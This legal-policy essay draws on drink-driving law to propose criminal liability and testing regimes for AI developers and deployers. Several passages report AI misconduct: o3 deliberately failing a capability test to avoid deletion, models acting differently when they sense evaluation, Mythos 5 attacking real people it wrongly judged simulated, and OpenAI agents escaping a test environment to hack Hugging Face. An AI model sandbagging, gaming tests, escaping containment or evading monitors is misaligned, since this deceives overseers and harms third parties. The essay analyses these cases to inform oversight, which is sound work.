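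In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model found internal evidence in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of evaluations into words, so evaluators cannot rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal it.

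At least one model has failed a test on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that the developers would delete models with high scores on a chemistry test. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. The experimenters had planted the note, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models fail on purpose without such a prompt, but it does show that a low score on a capability test can be misleading.

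A bad test result is harder to explain away. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the AISI test in which the model attacked real people. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. A court should therefore treat "it thought it was only a test" as a weak excuse.

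Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that because of this problem, outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. This makes the *Birchfield* comparison awkward, because the least intrusive tests, where an evaluator only sends prompts and reads answers, are also the easiest for a model to game. I would still allow evaluators to examine a model's internals on the company's premises without a warrant, because they can do this without taking the weights away or reading anyone's private messages.

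Another approach is to monitor the model in real use, as an interlock checks the driver on every journey. A monitor, usually a second AI model, reads what an agent does and can block an action before it causes harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A monitor also has the same false alarm problem as the car technology, because it has to judge an enormous number of actions, nearly all of them harmless.

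### What a failed test proves

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 AI systems and 2% of them break the limit, close to the share of drivers arrested at the *Sitz* checkpoint. The test catches 90% of those systems and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These figures are invented, but that accuracy would be respectable for a new kind of test.

There are 20 offenders, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 innocent systems. Only 18 of the 67 flagged systems are guilty, or 27%. In general, if a proportion *b* of systems break the limit, the test catches a proportion *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a proportion *f* of the rest:

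*share of flagged systems that are guilty = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)*

Suppose half the offenders the test would have caught realise they are being tested and behave well until it is over. Detection falls to 45%, and the false alarms stay the same.

| | Test catches 90% | Test catches 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders flagged, out of 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Innocent systems flagged, out of 980 | 49 | 49 |
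| Flagged systems that are guilty | 27% | 16% |
| Cleared systems that are guilty | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Guilty after failing a second, independent test | 87% | 62% |

Neither 27% nor 16% is nearly enough for a conviction. Courts avoid putting a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but most lawyers would probably want at least 90%. Even a civil penalty normally requires the claim to be more likely true than not.

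A single failed test could still justify a closer look. American police need probable cause to get a search warrant, and four justices said in *Texas v. Brown* (1983) that probable cause does not require a probability above 50%. A judge might accept a probability of 27%, though 16% is more doubtful. The regulator could also formally notify the operator of the result, so that the operator would find it harder to plead ignorance later. California's warning to convicted drunk drivers has the same effect.

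A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the better test, a second round would clear all but two or three of the 49 innocent systems, and 87% of the systems that failed twice would be guilty. But the errors may well not be independent. If both evaluators' scoring software mistakes an ordinary chemistry answer for a weapon recipe, the same innocent model will fail twice. Requiring two failures would also miss most offenders with the weaker test, since only about four of the 20 would fail both times.

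It is usually better to narrow the group before testing, as the police do. If the regulator used logs, a whistleblower or an earlier incident to identify a group in which half of the systems were over the limit, one failed test would make guilt 95% likely, or 90% with the weaker test. This would be enough for most civil penalties, and it could support a conviction when combined with the evidence used to narrow the group. A failed random inspection should start an investigation, but prosecutors should almost never rely on it alone.

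They could also choose tests that are difficult to fail by accident. A high score on multiple-choice questions about viruses may only reflect a broad knowledge of biology, so a false alarm rate of 5% is plausible. A model that breaks into a replica of a hospital's network can plainly do so, at least on that replica. If the evaluator keeps the full record and another laboratory can repeat the result on the stored copy, the false alarm rate could be very low. If 2% of systems are over the limit and the test detects 90% of them, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 1,000 for a single failed test to make guilt 95% likely.

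Tests like this do much less to make a pass reliable. In the example, a clean result from the better test cuts the chance that a system is over the limit from 2% to 0.2%, but a clean result from the weaker test cuts it only to 1.2%. A pass should therefore help an operator show that it took reasonable care, but it should not be a complete defence. An operator should not be able to rely on a pass if its own logs show that the model has been breaking into other people's computers.

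## Deciding who is liable and how heavily, with three worked cases

A failed test can show that a model exceeded the limit, but a court can only convict a person or a company. Alcohol law starts with the driver, who chose to drink and then to drive. It also applies to several other people, most of whom have a rough equivalent in AI.

### Everyone who can answer for a drunk journey

In Britain, a drunk person can commit an offence by being in charge of a car on a road or in another public place, even if the car is parked. In *DPP v Watkins* (1989), the High Court held that the owner, or whoever last drove the car, is normally in charge. He stops being in charge if he hands the car to somebody else, or if there is no realistic chance that he will take control again while drunk, for example because he is at home in bed. In *Sheldrake v DPP*, the House of Lords left it to the person in charge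 to prove that he was unlikely to drive, because he knows much better than the prosecution what he planned to do.

A car's owner can be guilty of an offence without being in the car. In Michigan, an owner who knowingly lets a drunk person drive it faces up to 93 days in jail, the same maximum as for a first drink-driving offence. If the driver kills somebody, the owner faces up to five years and the driver up to 15.

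Passengers usually commit no offence by accepting a lift from a drunk driver, although they can break the open-container rule. But in *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), an English court upheld a car owner's conviction for driving at a dangerous speed without deciding whether he or his companion was the driver. Even if she was driving, he was guilty because he was in the car and could have stopped her.

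The bar can be liable too. In England, knowingly selling alcohol to a drunk person carries a fine of up to £1,000, and many US states let a drunk driver's victims sue the bar that served him. Someone who secretly spikes a driver's drink can be guilty of procuring the drink-driving, as the Court of Appeal held in *Attorney General's Reference (No 1 of 1975)*. The court thought a host who keeps filling a guest's glass was in a different position, because the guest knows what he is drinking and can decide not to drive.

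| AI role | Closest person in alcohol law | When liability makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer, which runs the model for itself or its customers | Driver, or person in charge if the model is switched off | The model breaks the limit, or anyone could start it |
| User, who gives the model instructions | Passenger | He removes a safeguard or asks for a crime |
| Host, which rents out the computers | Owner who lends a car | It knows about the breach and lets it continue |
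| Supplier, which hands over the weights | Bar | It knows that the recipient cannot or will not control the model |
| Developer, which trains the model | None | It runs the model itself, or hides a danger from the deployer |

Alcohol law offers little guidance on manufacturers. A brewer cannot control what drinkers do, and a car maker cannot stop its customers from drinking. An AI developer has far more control than either, because it builds in many of the safeguards and often keeps the weights. A developer that conceals a dangerous capability from a deployer is rather like someone who spikes a driver's drink.

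Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, suggests that hosts share strict civil liability with users, so that a victim could claim the whole loss from either. This would help victims get paid, but it is too broad for a criminal offence, because a company that rents out thousands of computers may not know what is running on one of them. Britain's exemption for hosts of abuse image generators is a better model for criminal cases, because a host loses the exemption only if it fails to act on what it knows.

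### Who drives when the car drives itself

California's drink-driving law applies to people who "drive", which courts interpret as deliberately making a vehicle move. A passenger who grabs the steering wheel can count as driving, and the engine does not have to be on. In 2018, a man passed out in his Tesla on San Francisco's Bay Bridge with more than twice the legal limit of alcohol in his blood. When he woke up, he argued that he had not been driving drunk because the car was on autopilot.

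The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2502* (2026) analyses a bill that responds to this argument. The bill defines "drive" to include the volitional movement of a car at automation Levels 0 to 3, on an engineering scale of 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to be ready to take over. The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 0 before the Senate committee considered it in June 2026.

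The bill leaves out the drunk man in the back seat of a fully automated car. According to the analysis, prosecutors may find it very difficult to prove that he moved the car deliberately. Leaving him out seems right, since he is much like a taxi passenger and does not need to be sober. But California separately defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who switches the automation on. The man in the back could therefore be operating the car without driving it, and he might be committing a crime if the state's drink-driving law used "operate" instead of "drive".

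An AI statute has to make the same choice. An office worker who approves each step an agent takes is like a Level 2 driver. If she gives the agent a goal at six o'clock and goes home, she is closer to a passenger, and the company that controls the safeguards is the operator. The draft impaired-operation offence covers anyone who runs a model or lets other people run it, which could include both of them. A narrower definition might say:

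A person operates a running model if he can change or switch off its safeguards, or if he has agreed to supervise it and has a realistic chance of stopping it.

The words "realistic chance" are there to stop companies from writing a duty of constant supervision into their terms and blaming the user for everything. After the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not Uber, which was testing the car. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, points out that people who monitor self-driving cars predictably lose concentration. AI agents are even harder to watch because they can make hundreds of decisions in a row, and Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, thinks that checking every one would slow the technology drastically.

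### Why an agent's act is hard to charge to a company

Most crimes require both an act and a blameworthy state of mind, and the law recognises neither in software. A company can be guilty of a crime, but only through people. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes the two main rules. American law holds a company responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. English law is narrower and holds a company responsible for what a senior manager does within his authority. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager. If an agent breaks into a computer and no human at the company intended it, there is no guilty person whose crime can be attributed to the company.

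Courts can convict a criminal who acts through an unthinking participant. In the sixteenth-century case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she innocently passed it to their child, who died. The man was guilty of murder. By the same reasoning, a user who told an AI agent to rob a bank would be guilty of the robbery.

This approach doesn't work if nobody intended the crime. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has built an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to do the physical work. The user and the developer intended nothing illegal, and the hired workers may not know they are part of a scheme.

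Krook considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker would each be liable in five such scenarios. Of the 20 results, he finds clear liability in one and no liability in nine, while the other ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected. These totals make the gap in liability look somewhat larger than it is, because five of the results concern the agent itself, which no court could convict. The results for developers are more worrying, because they are not clearly liable in any of the five scenarios. The prosecution's best chance is a charge of criminal negligence when a user jailbreaks a model, or gets around its safeguards.

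Krook contrasts developers with the owner in *Du Cros*, who was in the passenger seat, because a developer is not present when a stranger types a prompt. The contrast is fair for a public chatbot, but a developer that runs its own agents in its own tests is present, as the owner was.

The offences in a layered scheme mostly avoid this problem. A drunk driver is guilty of driving drunk whether or not he crashes, and an AI company would similarly be guilty of keeping or running a model in unsafe conditions, whatever the model then did. Employees keep and run the model, so the ordinary rules on corporate liability apply. A legislature needs a new rule mainly for offences that depend on what the AI agent did.

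### Three ways to reach the company

Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would treat some AI systems as employees. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) applies this to any algorithm that a company substantially controls and substantially benefits from. To determine the company's state of mind, Diamantis (2019) would ask what a court would conclude if employees had behaved in the same way. If a company's staff had broken into other people's systems dozens of times and the company had carried on as before, a jury could infer that the company did not care. It could infer the same if AI agents had done the breaking in. This approach would also reduce the incentive to replace people with software, which companies can now do to limit their liability.

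The theory might not make OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI benefited from its agents in general, but this attack ruined OpenAI's own test. American law normally holds a company liable for an employee's act only if the employee acted at least partly for the company's benefit, and an employee who burgles another firm to cheat in an internal exam is acting mostly for his own. OpenAI could also argue that it had lost control of the agents. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, later set out criteria for theories of this kind and found that most existing theories fail them.

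Slabe has three further objections. Attribution ignores the quality of a company's safeguards, so a careful company is as guilty as a careless one. A pattern of conduct may be hard to prove. And prosecutors would have to fit an agent's behaviour into crimes that legislatures wrote for humans.

Slabe proposes a new offence based on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud. Under that law, if someone associated with a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In the AI version, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only internally. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

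This is probably the best of the available rules for harm that has already happened. The trial would concern the safeguards, and the company would have to produce the evidence, most of which it holds. But "developed and deployed" should be "developed or deployed", because the current wording, read literally, excludes a hospital that runs another company's model without any safeguards. With that change, the court would have to judge each organisation's precautions by how much control it had.

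Courts also need to be free to find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tugs had them at the time. The court thought an industry could not set its own standard by being slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

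Krook would go further and impose strict criminal liability on developers whose agents create risks to society as a whole. He concedes the main difficulty, that people can still jailbreak models after more than 20 years of research into such attacks. A strict offence would therefore convict some companies for failing to do something nobody knows how to do. Slabe rejects such an offence partly because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express.

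The third approach also makes individuals liable. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, if a company commits the offence concerning abuse image generators with the "consent or connivance" of a director, manager, secretary or similar officer, that person is guilty too. Connivance roughly means knowing what is going on and letting it happen. The rule also covers anyone who purports to hold such a position, so a person who runs the company without a formal appointment can also be guilty.

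This doesn't solve the attribution problem, because the company must have committed the offence first. It also misses executives who never ask what their company is doing. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 covers them by also making officers liable for company offences attributable to their neglect. For AI, a legislature could reserve prison for consent and connivance, and punish neglect with a fine or a ban on running a company. The Australian workplace manslaughter offences that Slabe worked on are harsher, exposing officers to up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death.

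### Penalties in rising order

California's drink-driving penalties rise with the result, the degree of carelessness and the driver's record. The suggested AI penalties follow the same order:

| Conduct | California alcohol law | Suggested AI penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Open container | Fine | Fine |
| Unlawful possession | Fine or community service for under-21s | Fine, or up to 6 months for ignoring an order to register or delete the model |
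| Impaired operation without injury | Up to 6 months for a first offence | Daily fine, and up to 1 year for individuals who knew |
| Serious harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented | Up to 4 years for a death without gross negligence | Large fine and a court-supervised safety programme, with up to 5 years for officers who consented or connived |
| Death caused by gross negligence | 4, 6 or 10 years | General manslaughter law |
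| The same after a relevant conviction | 15 years to life | General law, with the earlier conviction as evidence of knowledge |

*Gov. Newsom signs 4 new California DUI laws; advocates want more* (Lewis and Hepler, 2026) reports that measures signed in September make it easier to charge repeat drunk drivers in California with a felony, and with murder if they kill someone. Unlike a driver who buys a new car, an AI company could try to get rid of its record by moving its next model to a new subsidiary, so previous convictions should follow the parent company.

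Fines for impaired operation should accumulate daily because a flat fine gives a company no reason to stop after the first day. A company that discovers a breach should also have a reason to report it. If the fine is *F* and the regulator has a probability *q* of finding out anyway, staying silent costs the company *q × F* on average. Reporting costs *r × F*, where *r* is the share of the fine that remains after a discount. A company that cares only about money will report if:

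*r < q*

With a 20% chance of discovery, the discount would have to exceed 80%, which is generous to a company that broke the law. If the legislature doubled the fine for concealment, the expected fine for staying silent would also double, and a discount of just over 60% would be enough. Reliable logs and regular evaluations would increase *q*, so the discount could be smaller still.

### One event, several offences

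A single mistake can break several of these rules. Under *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), two offences are separate if each requires proof of something that the other does not. The open-container offence requires proof of an outside connection, and impaired operation requires proof of a running model. An American prosecutor could therefore charge both, and a judge might punish both, unless the statute forbids it. The draft open-container rule does forbid it, but the same protection needs to cover the possession offence.

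The statute can allow two convictions for the same act. In *People v. Sanchez* (2001), California's Supreme Court allowed a drunk driver's convictions for both murder and gross vehicular manslaughter over the same death, although state law lets a judge punish a single act only once. The same arrangement makes sense for AI, because the convictions record everything the company did wrong, and if an appeal court overturns the more serious one, the other can still support a sentence.

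The statute should also say how many offences an event counts as. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a prosecutor might count 700 crimes. In *Bell v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that a man who had taken two women across a state line in the same car for "immoral purposes" had committed one offence, because Congress had not clearly said that each woman counted separately. An AI statute could count one offence for each attack and one for each day of a continuing breach. If each agent counted separately, a company that used 700 small agents would face 700 times the penalty of a company that did the same damage with one large agent.

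None of this stops different governments from punishing the same event. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court confirmed that a state and the federal government can each prosecute someone for the same conduct. The constitutional protection against double punishment also doesn't usually prevent a civil penalty in addition to a criminal one. This is a practical concern for AI companies. By late August 2026, Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states had jointly demanded records and tighter controls. Pennsylvania was among the states that wrote to the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A federal AI statute should at least require courts to consider fines a company has already paid.

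### Three cases

The first case is OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation of agents' hacking abilities, which it ran with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. Slabe summarises an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

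In the second case, a man downloads a model that can break into hospital systems, which puts it at Level 2 of the schedule for impaired operation. He knows that someone else has already removed its refusal training. He keeps the file on his home computer and never runs it.

In the third case, a software firm runs a Level 2 agent for its customers. A routine update switches off the monitor that checks the agent's actions. Nobody notices for a month, but no harm results.

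| Offence or claim | Status | OpenAI's tests | Stored model | Lapsed monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered possession | Draft | No, if registered | Yes, if the model is on the list | No, if registered |
| Open container | Draft | Yes, unless OpenAI proves its defence | Yes, if the computer is online | Only once the firm knows |
| Impaired operation | Draft | Probably | No | Yes, if the firm ought to have noticed |
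| Refusing an evaluation | Draft | No | No | No |
| Failing to prevent harm | Slabe's proposal | Depends on the threshold and the precautions | No | No |
| Hacking | In force | Probably not | No | No |
| Reckless endangerment | In force in many states | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Missing safeguards (Article 437-bis) | In force in Italy | Probably not, even if Italian law applied | No | No |
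| Abuse image generators | Enacted in Britain, but perhaps not in force | No | Only if someone adapted the model for such images | No |
| Breaking a published safety framework | In force in California (civil) | Possibly | No | Only if a large developer had promised the monitoring |
| Unfair competition | In force in California (civil) | State is suing | No | Possibly, if the firm misled customers |

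Every "yes" in this table depends on a law that does not exist.

### OpenAI's tests and Anthropic's open environments

Existing criminal law would be hard to apply to the first case. Hacking statutes generally require that a person meant to get into the computer. Reckless endangerment requires a danger of death or serious injury, which stealing test answers does not normally create. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that even the newer state AI statutes arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

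The draft open-container rule fits this case much better. The models were unsealed, because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, and the agents reached the internet. A regulator could not have listed an experimental model in advance, so prosecutors would have to prove its capability from OpenAI's test results. This should not be hard, because the test was designed to measure how well the model could hack.

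OpenAI would argue that it took reasonable steps to isolate the agents and closed the connection promptly once it knew. The facts are in dispute. OpenAI did try to isolate the agents, but Porcaro cites a Reuters report that the company did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A company that runs hundreds of agents capable of hacking and learns of a breach from the victim will have trouble proving that it monitored them carefully.

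For impaired operation, the invented schedule allows safeguards at Level 2 to fail in one attempt out of 1,000. The safeguards failed to stop 700 agents from joining an attack, so OpenAI would seem to be far over the limit. Its lawyers might reply that the company had run a million agent sessions, which would put the failure rate at 0.07%, within the limit. The schedule therefore has to count only attempts to do something dangerous. Otherwise a company could get under the limit by running more harmless tasks, just as a driver could if the law averaged his blood alcohol over a year.

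In the three intrusions that Anthropic first found in its own records, the agents did not need to escape. According to Slabe, the company had failed to seal the test environments "due to a misunderstanding". If the models lacked a required safeguard, this would be an even clearer open-container offence than OpenAI's, because the connection was there from the start. Anthropic could offer its misunderstanding as a defence, but that defence requires reasonable steps, which here means a competent check of the network. The company should get a large discount for searching its records and publishing what it found.

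### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information.

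These allegations sound a lot like recklessness, but the case is civil. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim requires proof beyond reasonable doubt or proof that anyone's life was in danger. A court could also order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests, which may matter more than any penalty.

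The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends mostly on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. But California courts have counted misleading statements by the number of people they reached. If OpenAI's assurances about safety had misled a million customers, the maximum would be $5bn. The state could therefore collect far more for what OpenAI said about its tests than for running them dangerously.

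The lawsuit has also shown that there is no duty to hand over evidence quickly. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted communications. The draft duty to be tested would have required OpenAI to keep complete logs of its agents' actions and let an evaluator in within two days of a serious incident.

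OpenAI has publicly replied that the lawsuit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support that claim, but as a defence it has the same weakness as the tugboat owners' argument about radios. The defence would be stronger if OpenAI could show that the missing precautions did not exist yet, or that a careful laboratory would have suffered the same attack.

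### The model nobody runs

The man with the stored model commits the possession offence if a regulator has listed the model and he has let the 60 days pass without registering or deleting it. He also commits the open-container offence if his computer is online. If he keeps the file on a drive in a drawer, only the possession offence applies, because somebody would have to plug in the drive and connect the computer before the model could do anything.

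He does not have the defence open to a drunk man asleep in his car, who can try to prove that he was not going to drive. That defence works because the danger passes by morning, whereas the file will be just as dangerous next year, and neither he nor the court can know what he will want to do with it then. Somebody else could also steal it or run it. He could avoid the open-container offence by encrypting the file and leaving the key with somebody he trusts, much as a drinker hands over his car keys, but he would still have to register.

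His punishment should be light. He has ignored two fairly easy rules and hurt nobody, so a single fine is enough. Prison would make sense only if a regulator ordered him to register or delete the model and he refused. Britain's five-year maximum sentence for abuse image generators reflects their criminal purpose, and a general model that happens to be good at hacking does not justify a comparable sentence.

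### A month without monitoring

The software firm has been lucky, and we can estimate how lucky. Suppose its filters miss 2% of dangerous attempts, and the monitor misses 4% of those that get past the filters. Together they miss 0.08% of dangerous attempts, just within the Level 2 limit of 0.1%. Without the monitor, the filters miss 2%, which is 20 times the limit.

The schedule assumed 10,000 dangerous attempts a year and a one in 1,000 chance that a failure is fatal. If all of those attempts were aimed at this firm's agent, about 17 would succeed during the month, and the chance of a fatal attack would be roughly one in 60. If firms were punished only after causing harm, about one in 60 firms that did this would face a severe penalty, and the rest would conclude that monitoring was unnecessary because they had hurt no one.

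Impaired operation covers all 60 if they ought to have noticed the lapse. A firm that runs a dangerous agent should have an alarm that goes off when the monitor stops, so missing a month-long lapse is much harder to excuse than missing one of ten minutes. At $100,000 a day, the fine for 30 days would be $3m. If the monitor cost $10,000 a day to run, the lapse saved the firm $300,000. Even a 20% chance of being caught would make the expected fine $600,000, twice what the firm saved.

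The open-container offence is less useful here because it requires knowledge that the model is unsealed, so the firm was not guilty while the lapse went unnoticed. That would change if an engineer spotted the problem on the tenth day and decided to leave it until the next scheduled update. In the United States, the law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so the offence would begin that day. In England, it might not begin until a senior manager found out. An English drafter should state that the knowledge of anyone responsible for the safeguards counts as the company's knowledge, or companies will have a reason to keep such problems from senior managers.

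## Checking whether each offence reduces harm

A legislature that copies the alcohol offences assumes that they reduce harm. Researchers have tested this for decades, mostly by comparing American states that passed a law with states that had not yet passed it. The evidence is fairly good for some offences and weak for others.

### The drinking age

Carpenter and Dobkin (2007), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, compared Americans just under 21 with Americans just over 21. The two groups are nearly the same age, so if deaths jump at 21, the likely cause is legal access to alcohol. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. They fit one line to the death rates below 21 and another to those above it, then measure the gap between the lines at 21. Carpenter and Dobkin found that at 21, people drank on 21% more days and deaths in motor vehicle accidents rose by 14%.

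*The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2011) also looked at what happened when states changed their drinking ages in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Conversable Economist's *The Case Against Reducing the Drinking Age* (2011), both methods suggest that lowering the age to 18 would cause about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 people in the age group. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Crime* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2015) found that Californians just over 21 were also 5.9% more likely to be arrested than those just under.

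The jump in road deaths is less stable than the others. DeSimone's *Alcohol-Induced Deaths & the Minimum Legal Drinking Age* repeats the analysis with deaths from 2007 to 2015. The jump in road deaths was not distinguishable from chance over the whole period, but it was very clear from 2010 onwards.

Miron and Tetelbaum, in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, raise the deeper problem that deaths might jump at whatever age people first get easy access to alcohol. If so, a drinking age of 18 would move the jump to 18 and might not add many deaths overall.

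Another analysis covered road deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds in every state from 1976 to 2005. It also showed a benefit at first, with about 8% fewer deaths under a drinking age of 21. But most of that benefit came from states that had raised the age before Congress threatened to withhold their highway money in 1984. In states that raised it after 1984, the estimated reduction in deaths was less than 1%.

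The states that raised their drinking age later are the better test because most were responding to Congress, whereas a state that acts by choice may be worried about drunk driving and cracking down on it in other ways. But the estimate for the later states is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall in deaths of about 8% to a rise of about 7%, so it barely excludes the benefit that Miron and Tetelbaum were challenging. They also found about 10% more deaths among drivers aged 17 and under when the drinking age was 21, which nobody has explained very convincingly.

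Most other researchers find a benefit from a higher drinking age. *Environmental and Contextual Considerations* describes a review of more than 49 studies, in which alcohol-related crashes rose by 10% when states lowered the drinking age and fell by 16% among under-21s when states raised it. The drinking age of 21 probably saves lives, though perhaps fewer than the 21,887 that NHTSA had credited it with by 2002.

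None of this evidence isolates the effect of the possession offence, because states also banned shops and bars from selling to people under 21. The sales ban alone might have achieved most of the benefit.

The evidence on Prohibition has the same limitation. Because alcohol sales were illegal and there were no sales figures, Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel (1991) estimated drinking from deaths caused by cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals. They concluded that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60–70% within several years. Wartime restrictions and state bans had already reduced drinking before 1920, so the effect of the national ban is hard to isolate. Federal law also let people keep liquor at home, so the recovery is better evidence of how hard it was to stop bootleggers than of the effect of punishing possession.

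### Blood alcohol limits

Ruth Shults and colleagues (2001) reviewed nine studies of states that lowered the blood-alcohol limit from 0.10% to 0.08% and found a median 7% fall in alcohol-related deaths. Donald Freeman (2007) used more years of data, accounted for the similarity between a state's death rates from one year to the next, and found no effect from lowering the limit. He found that deaths did fall when states let officials suspend a driver's licence before a conviction.

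In *New Evidence on the Causal Impact of Traffic Safety Laws*, Wright and Lee (2017) got both answers from similar data. They first compared whole states between 1986 and 2005, as most researchers do. They then compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, because people there tend to live in similar ways under different laws. The table gives the estimated change in yearly drunk-driving deaths per 100,000 people.

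| Law | Comparing states | Comparing neighbouring counties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% limit for adults | −0.44 | +0.46, could be chance |
| 0.02% limit for under-21s | −0.39, borderline | −1.40 |
| Open-container law | −0.30, could be chance | −1.02 |

The 0.08% limit appears to reduce deaths in one column and to have no effect in the other. Wright and Lee give sensible reasons for preferring the county results, but a law's apparent effect should not depend this much on the comparison group. The evidence is strongest for the lower limit for young drivers, because the estimate is negative in both columns.

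NHTSA evaluated Utah's 0.05% limit by comparing 2019, the first full year under it, with 2016, the last full year before the state passed the law. Fatal crashes fell from 259 to 225. Per mile driven, they fell by 19.8% in Utah and 5.6% in the rest of the country. This is encouraging, but with so few crashes, a gap that large would appear by chance in about one in 14 such comparisons. The evidence also comes from only one state, where people drink unusually little, and the pandemic disrupted driving everywhere a year later.

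The cleanest study is by Benjamin Hansen (2015), who used more than 500,000 breath test records from Washington State. A driver who tests at 0.079% is nearly identical to one who tests at 0.081%, but only the second is over the limit. Hansen found that drivers just above 0.08% were about 2 percentage points (17%) less likely to be caught drunk driving again than drivers just below it. At 0.15%, where penalties increase, reoffending fell by another percentage point (9%).

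Drivers can't choose their readings that precisely, so it is a matter of luck who gets the harsher treatment. This makes Hansen's result much more convincing than a comparison between states. It shows that punishing a drunk driver makes him less likely to drive drunk again. But it covers only drivers whom police had already stopped and tested, so it doesn't show how many people the limit deters in the first place.

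### Where the open-container figures come from

Campaigners for open-container laws sound more confident than the research justifies. AAA's *Resources and Tools* (2025) says that these laws do reduce impaired driving, citing federal data that show fewer impaired-driving crashes in states with strong laws.

The main federal study is NHTSA's *Open Container Laws & Alcohol Involved Crashes* (2002), by Stuster, Burns and Fiorentino. They looked at four states that tightened their open-container laws in 1999: Iowa, Maine, Rhode Island and South Dakota. In the first six months of enforcement, the share of fatal crashes that involved alcohol fell in three of them, but none of the falls was statistically significant. Across the four states combined, the share went from 26.9% to 25.8%. All four already had an open-container law, so the study could only measure the effect of tightening one.

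Stuster and colleagues also compared all the states in 1999. Alcohol was involved in 41.8% of fatal crashes in the places with no open-container law (three states and Puerto Rico), 40.7% in states whose laws fell short of the federal standard, and 38.1% in states that had met the standard since before 1998. The share was lowest, at 37.0%, in 17 states that began meeting the standard between July 1998 and October 2000.

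Thirteen of those 17 states had not changed their laws by January 2000, so the new laws cannot explain their low figure for 1999. States with less drunk driving may have found it easier to pass the law. The difference between states with no law and states with a weak one is also small enough to be due to chance.

Drivers' beliefs also make the comparison harder to interpret. In a 1999 survey that NHTSA reports, 82% of people in Connecticut and 76% in Mississippi thought their state banned open containers, although neither did. Passing a law can't deter many more people if most already think it exists.

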